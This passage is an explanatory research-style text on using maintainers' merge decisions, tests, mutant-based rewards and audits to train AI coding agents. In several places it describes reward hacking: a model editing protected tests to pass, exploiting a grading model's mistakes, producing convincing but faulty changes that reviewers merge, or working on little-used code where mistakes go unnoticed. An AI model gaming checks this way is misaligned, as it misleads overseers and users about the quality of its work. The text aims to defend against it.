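With an expected rate of 84%, a merge counts +0.16 and a rejection −0.84. With an expected rate of 33%, a merge counts +0.67 and a rejection −0.33. A model that does exactly as well as expected averages zero in both projects:

0.84 × 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.84 = 0
0.33 × 0.67 − 0.67 × 0.33 = 0

Sending more work to the lenient project therefore no longer raises the average. The model gains only if people merge its changes more often than they usually merge agents' work in that project.

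This can't make a careless review informative. If an operator merges 95% of changes whether or not they are correct, b is 0.95, and correct and incorrect changes both average zero. Each outcome still adjusts the model's weights, but in a direction unrelated to correctness. If people merge correct changes with chance m₁ and incorrect ones with chance m₀, the difference in average reward is

(m₁ − b) − (m₀ − b) = m₁ − m₀.

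The expected rate cancels out, so the adjustment doesn't widen the gap between correct and incorrect changes. A convincing but faulty change also keeps its advantage if the project's reviewers tend to miss the fault.

About 15% of the closed fixes in Qi and colleagues' sample went to repositories with no earlier decisions on other agent pull requests, so the team would have no expected rate for them. A short history is also unreliable. A project that has merged two out of two pull requests would have an expected rate of 100%, so its next merge would count for nothing. The team can reduce this problem by adding a few imaginary pull requests at the overall merge rate. Adding five at 57% gives this project an expected rate of (2 + 5 × 0.57) ÷ 7, or 69%.

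The team must also calculate the expected rate from the same kinds of cases it kept. Suppose a project merged 90 of 100 agent pull requests, and 80 of those were self-merges without review. People merged ten of the other 20, so the expected rate for reviewed work is 50%. If the team used 90% instead, the project's reviewed pull requests would average 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 even if nothing was unusual about them.

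A more detailed estimate could account for the type of task, or come from a merge predictor like that of Pansuriya and colleagues. For training, though, b should depend only on things the coding model can't change. If b rose with the clarity of the pull request's description, the model would get no credit for a merge it earned by explaining its work well.

Even a detailed estimate of whether a pull request will be merged leaves the individual decision uncertain. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* trained models to predict which security-related pull requests people would reject, using information available when each one was opened. The models' macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for merged and rejected pull requests) were only 0.58 to 0.60.

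Qi and colleagues recommend comparisons within repositories for studies that use merges to measure quality. They didn't train a model with this adjustment.

### Checking the code itself

People can merge a faulty change without noticing the fault, so the team training the model also needs evidence from the code. For tasks built from old pull requests, it can run the tests that came with the merged fix. In *Li²SAO*, the grading program applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and restores the protected test files before running the tests, so the model can't pass by editing them.

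A new pull request has no hidden tests, because nobody has fixed the problem before. The agent can write its own tests, but the team should require them to fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

The team can also measure claimed speed gains. The simpler of Qi and colleagues' two procedures takes at most 30 minutes per fix in an isolated environment with two processors, so checking 10,000 fixes would take up to 5,000 hours of computing time.

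A fix can improve measured performance and still break the code. Qi and colleagues at least partly reproduced the claims of ten rejected fixes, and two of those fixes broke something. One of them, in the terminal program VibeTunnel, cut network updates by 75% when data arrived in bursts, but stopped the program's animation for four seconds when data arrived steadily. A reward for speed therefore also needs tests of the code's behaviour.

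### Training a separate test writer

A model that misunderstands an issue may write a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes. For example, if a bug appears only with an empty list and the model overlooks this, it may change and test only how the code handles non-empty lists.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by training two copies of the model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, one to write tests and the other to repair code. The test writer receives the issue and the old code, but not the patch. A program checks that its test fails on the old code, then locks the test so the repair model can't change it. The repair model can revise its patch up to five times in response to the test results.

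During training, the program also runs each test on the reference fix and on up to eight other patches that official tests have classed as correct or incorrect. It calculates

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail).

A test gets a reward of 0 if it passes on the old code or fails on the reference fix. Otherwise, the reward is 0.2 if its balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1 if it is perfect. For example, a test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects three of four incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, so its reward is 0.5.

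Before training, the test writer produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix for 22.2% of issues in SWE-bench Verified. Imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. The table shows the share of issues the repair model solved with tests from each source.

| Source of tests | Untrained repair model | Trained repair model |
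|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained writer gave worse results than no tests, probably because the repair model changed good patches to satisfy wrong tests. With both models trained, the score rose from 61.2% to 72.6%. More than half of that gain came from better first attempts. The full system also used more computing time.

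Good tests are harder to write when an issue has many requirements. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol gained 0.7 percentage points from its own tests, compared with 11.8 from the official ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model's tests covered too few of the required behaviours.

The repair model reached a final score of 70.9% when trained with generated tests, compared with 72.6% when trained with official ones. Generated tests can therefore support training, though their mistakes may lower the score.

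### Rewarding tests that catch planted faults

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) have one model write both the patch and the test. To discourage weak tests, they reward the model for detecting mutants, which are copies of its patch with a deliberate fault. Fixed rules create some mutants, for example by changing a boundary or a logical condition, and a separate model writes others. The scoring program keeps only the mutants that fail the official tests and adds the model's other failed attempts at the same issue.

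The reward is

R = 3C + V + 0.4E + 0.2P,

where C is 1 for a correct patch and 0 otherwise. V scores the test, E the choice of where to edit, and P whether the model reproduced the bug before fixing it. V starts as the share of faulty versions that the test detects, plus 0.5 if it detects them all. The program subtracts 0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when it's wrong, or 0.25 if it rejects the patch when it's right. Together, V, E and P can change the reward by at most 2.6, so a correct patch always scores higher than an incorrect one.

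Mohsin and colleagues compared this reward with one for correctness alone, starting from the same model. On 270 issues kept out of training, the model's first attempt solved 35.2% before reinforcement learning, 39.6% with the correctness reward and 43.0% with the full reward. They also ran the models' tests on a fixed set of patches. The tests accepted 27% of the incorrect patches before reinforcement learning, 22% with the correctness reward and 12.6% with the full reward.

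The tests were less reliable on unfamiliar mistakes, rejecting 91% of mutants made with rules from training but only 74% of natural mistakes by other models. They also accepted only 78% of correct patches that solved an issue differently. In a separate run, Mohsin and colleagues penalised individual checks that rejected such patches, which raised the acceptance rate to 84%.

Detecting every mutant in a sample leaves some uncertainty even about similar mutants. If a test detects all M mutants drawn at random, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss is

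1 − 0.05^(1/M).

For 20 mutants, the limit is 14%. It doesn't apply to real mistakes, which may look nothing like the mutants.

### Combining tests with maintainers' decisions

Neither experiment used merges as a reward. A team could combine merges with tests by adapting the weights that Mohsin and colleagues chose:

R = 3C + (m − b).

Here, C is 1 if the change passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Since m − b lies between −1 and 1, a change that passes always scores higher than one that fails. A passing change that a lenient project rejects would score 3 − 0.84 = 2.16, while a failing change that a strict project merges would score 0.67. Maintainers' decisions would only affect the order of changes with the same test result. Readable code could still score higher than messy code that passes the same tests, but a merge decision couldn't correct the ranking when a test is wrong.

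Written criteria like those in FrontierCode could provide a separate score for scope, style and the quality of the tests. A good patch that a maintainer closed as a duplicate would then still earn some reward. But writing new criteria for every task would take too long, so a project would need general, reusable ones. A language model would also have to apply them, and the coding model could learn to exploit the grading model's mistakes.

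Wang and colleagues' critic chose correct patches more often when it was trained on both merges and other evidence, which offers some support for combining them.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Some faults appear only after the merge, so the team could lower the reward if someone later reverts or repairs the change. Nachuma and Zibran did not use reverts as a main outcome, because developers also revert changes when they refactor or redesign code. A follow-up fix is better evidence of a fault if someone confirms that it repairs the earlier change.

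Follow-up fixes are rare. Suppose 300 of 1,000 merged changes are faulty, and within 30 days people repair 10% of the faulty ones and make edits that look like repairs to 2% of the sound ones. The team would record 30 + 14 = 44 follow-up fixes, close to the 4.5% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. About 68% of the changes with a follow-up fix would be faulty, compared with 30% of all merged changes, so a fix would be useful evidence of a fault. But 270 of the other 956 changes, or 28%, would also be faulty, so the absence of a fix would be very weak evidence that a change is sound.

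The delay is also a problem, because a team with a five-hour training cycle like Cursor's would replace its model 144 times while waiting 30 days for an outcome. Late outcomes may be more useful for training a reward model, which can learn what kinds of changes later need repair and use this to score new work immediately.

Waiting longer reveals more faults, but it also allows more unrelated changes to the code. Differences can be hard to detect even in large samples. With 2,275 merged pull requests in each group, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that most differences between agents and people were not statistically significant, and differences between two versions of the same model may be even smaller.

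A reward for avoiding repairs could also encourage the model to work on code that few people use, where nobody would find its mistakes.

### Auditing merged changes during training

None of these corrections guarantees that a higher reward means better code, so the team needs to check a random sample of merged changes with tests or reviewers that play no part in the reward. If the team also trained the model on those tests, the model could learn to pass them without becoming more reliable in general.

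Suppose the team assigns similar tasks at random to an old and a new version of its model, then audits 400 merged changes from each. The numbers are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | 70% | 80% |
| Correct changes in the audit | 280 of 400 (70%) | 248 of 400 (62%) |
| Correct merges per 100 pull requests | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Faulty merges per 100 pull requests | 21.0 | 30.4 |

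The new version produces ten more merges per 100 pull requests, but almost all of the increase is faulty. If the merge rates come from so many pull requests that their own error is negligible, the 95% margin for the change in correct merges is

1.96 × √(0.80² × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400 + 0.70² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 400) = 0.049,

or 4.9 per 100 pull requests. Correct merges could therefore have fallen by 4.3 or risen by 5.5. Even in the best case, faulty merges rose by 4.5 per 100. The team should stop training, return to the old version and find out what made the faulty changes easier to merge.

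With 200 audited changes per version, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The margin also grows if many of the changes come from the same projects, because changes within a project tend to be similar in quality. With five changes from each project and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the margin for the larger audit would rise from 4.9 to 6.6 points. Sampling one change per project avoids this, but it gives every project equal weight, however many changes it merged.

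Errors in the audit can hide a decline in correctness. Suppose its tests accept 80% of correct changes and 12.6% of incorrect ones, the rates that Mohsin and colleagues measured for their trained model on the fixed set of patches. An eight-point drop in correctness would then lower the share of changes that pass by only 5.4 points, from 59.8% to 54.4%. The team would need roughly twice as many checks to detect the drop with the same confidence. Having people also review some of the changes would help estimate these error rates.

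Frequent audits can also raise false alarms. If the team runs 20 audits, each with a 5% threshold, it should expect about one alarm by chance. After an alarm, the team could pause training and check a new random sample before discarding the model.

Such audits could detect the pattern in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where approval rose but correctness did not. Cursor's checks on new versions of Composer serve a similar purpose, but they use a fixed set of tests rather than a random sample of merged changes.

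Also auditing rejected changes would show whether the model had become less accurate or people had become more willing to merge its mistakes. Suppose people rejected 20 of the new version's changes per 100 pull requests, and five of those 20 were correct. Adding the 49.6 correct merges gives 54.6 correct changes, of which people merged 91%. They also merged 30.4 of the 45.4 incorrect changes, or 67%. The team could compare these rates with the old version's to decide whether to work on the code or on the review.
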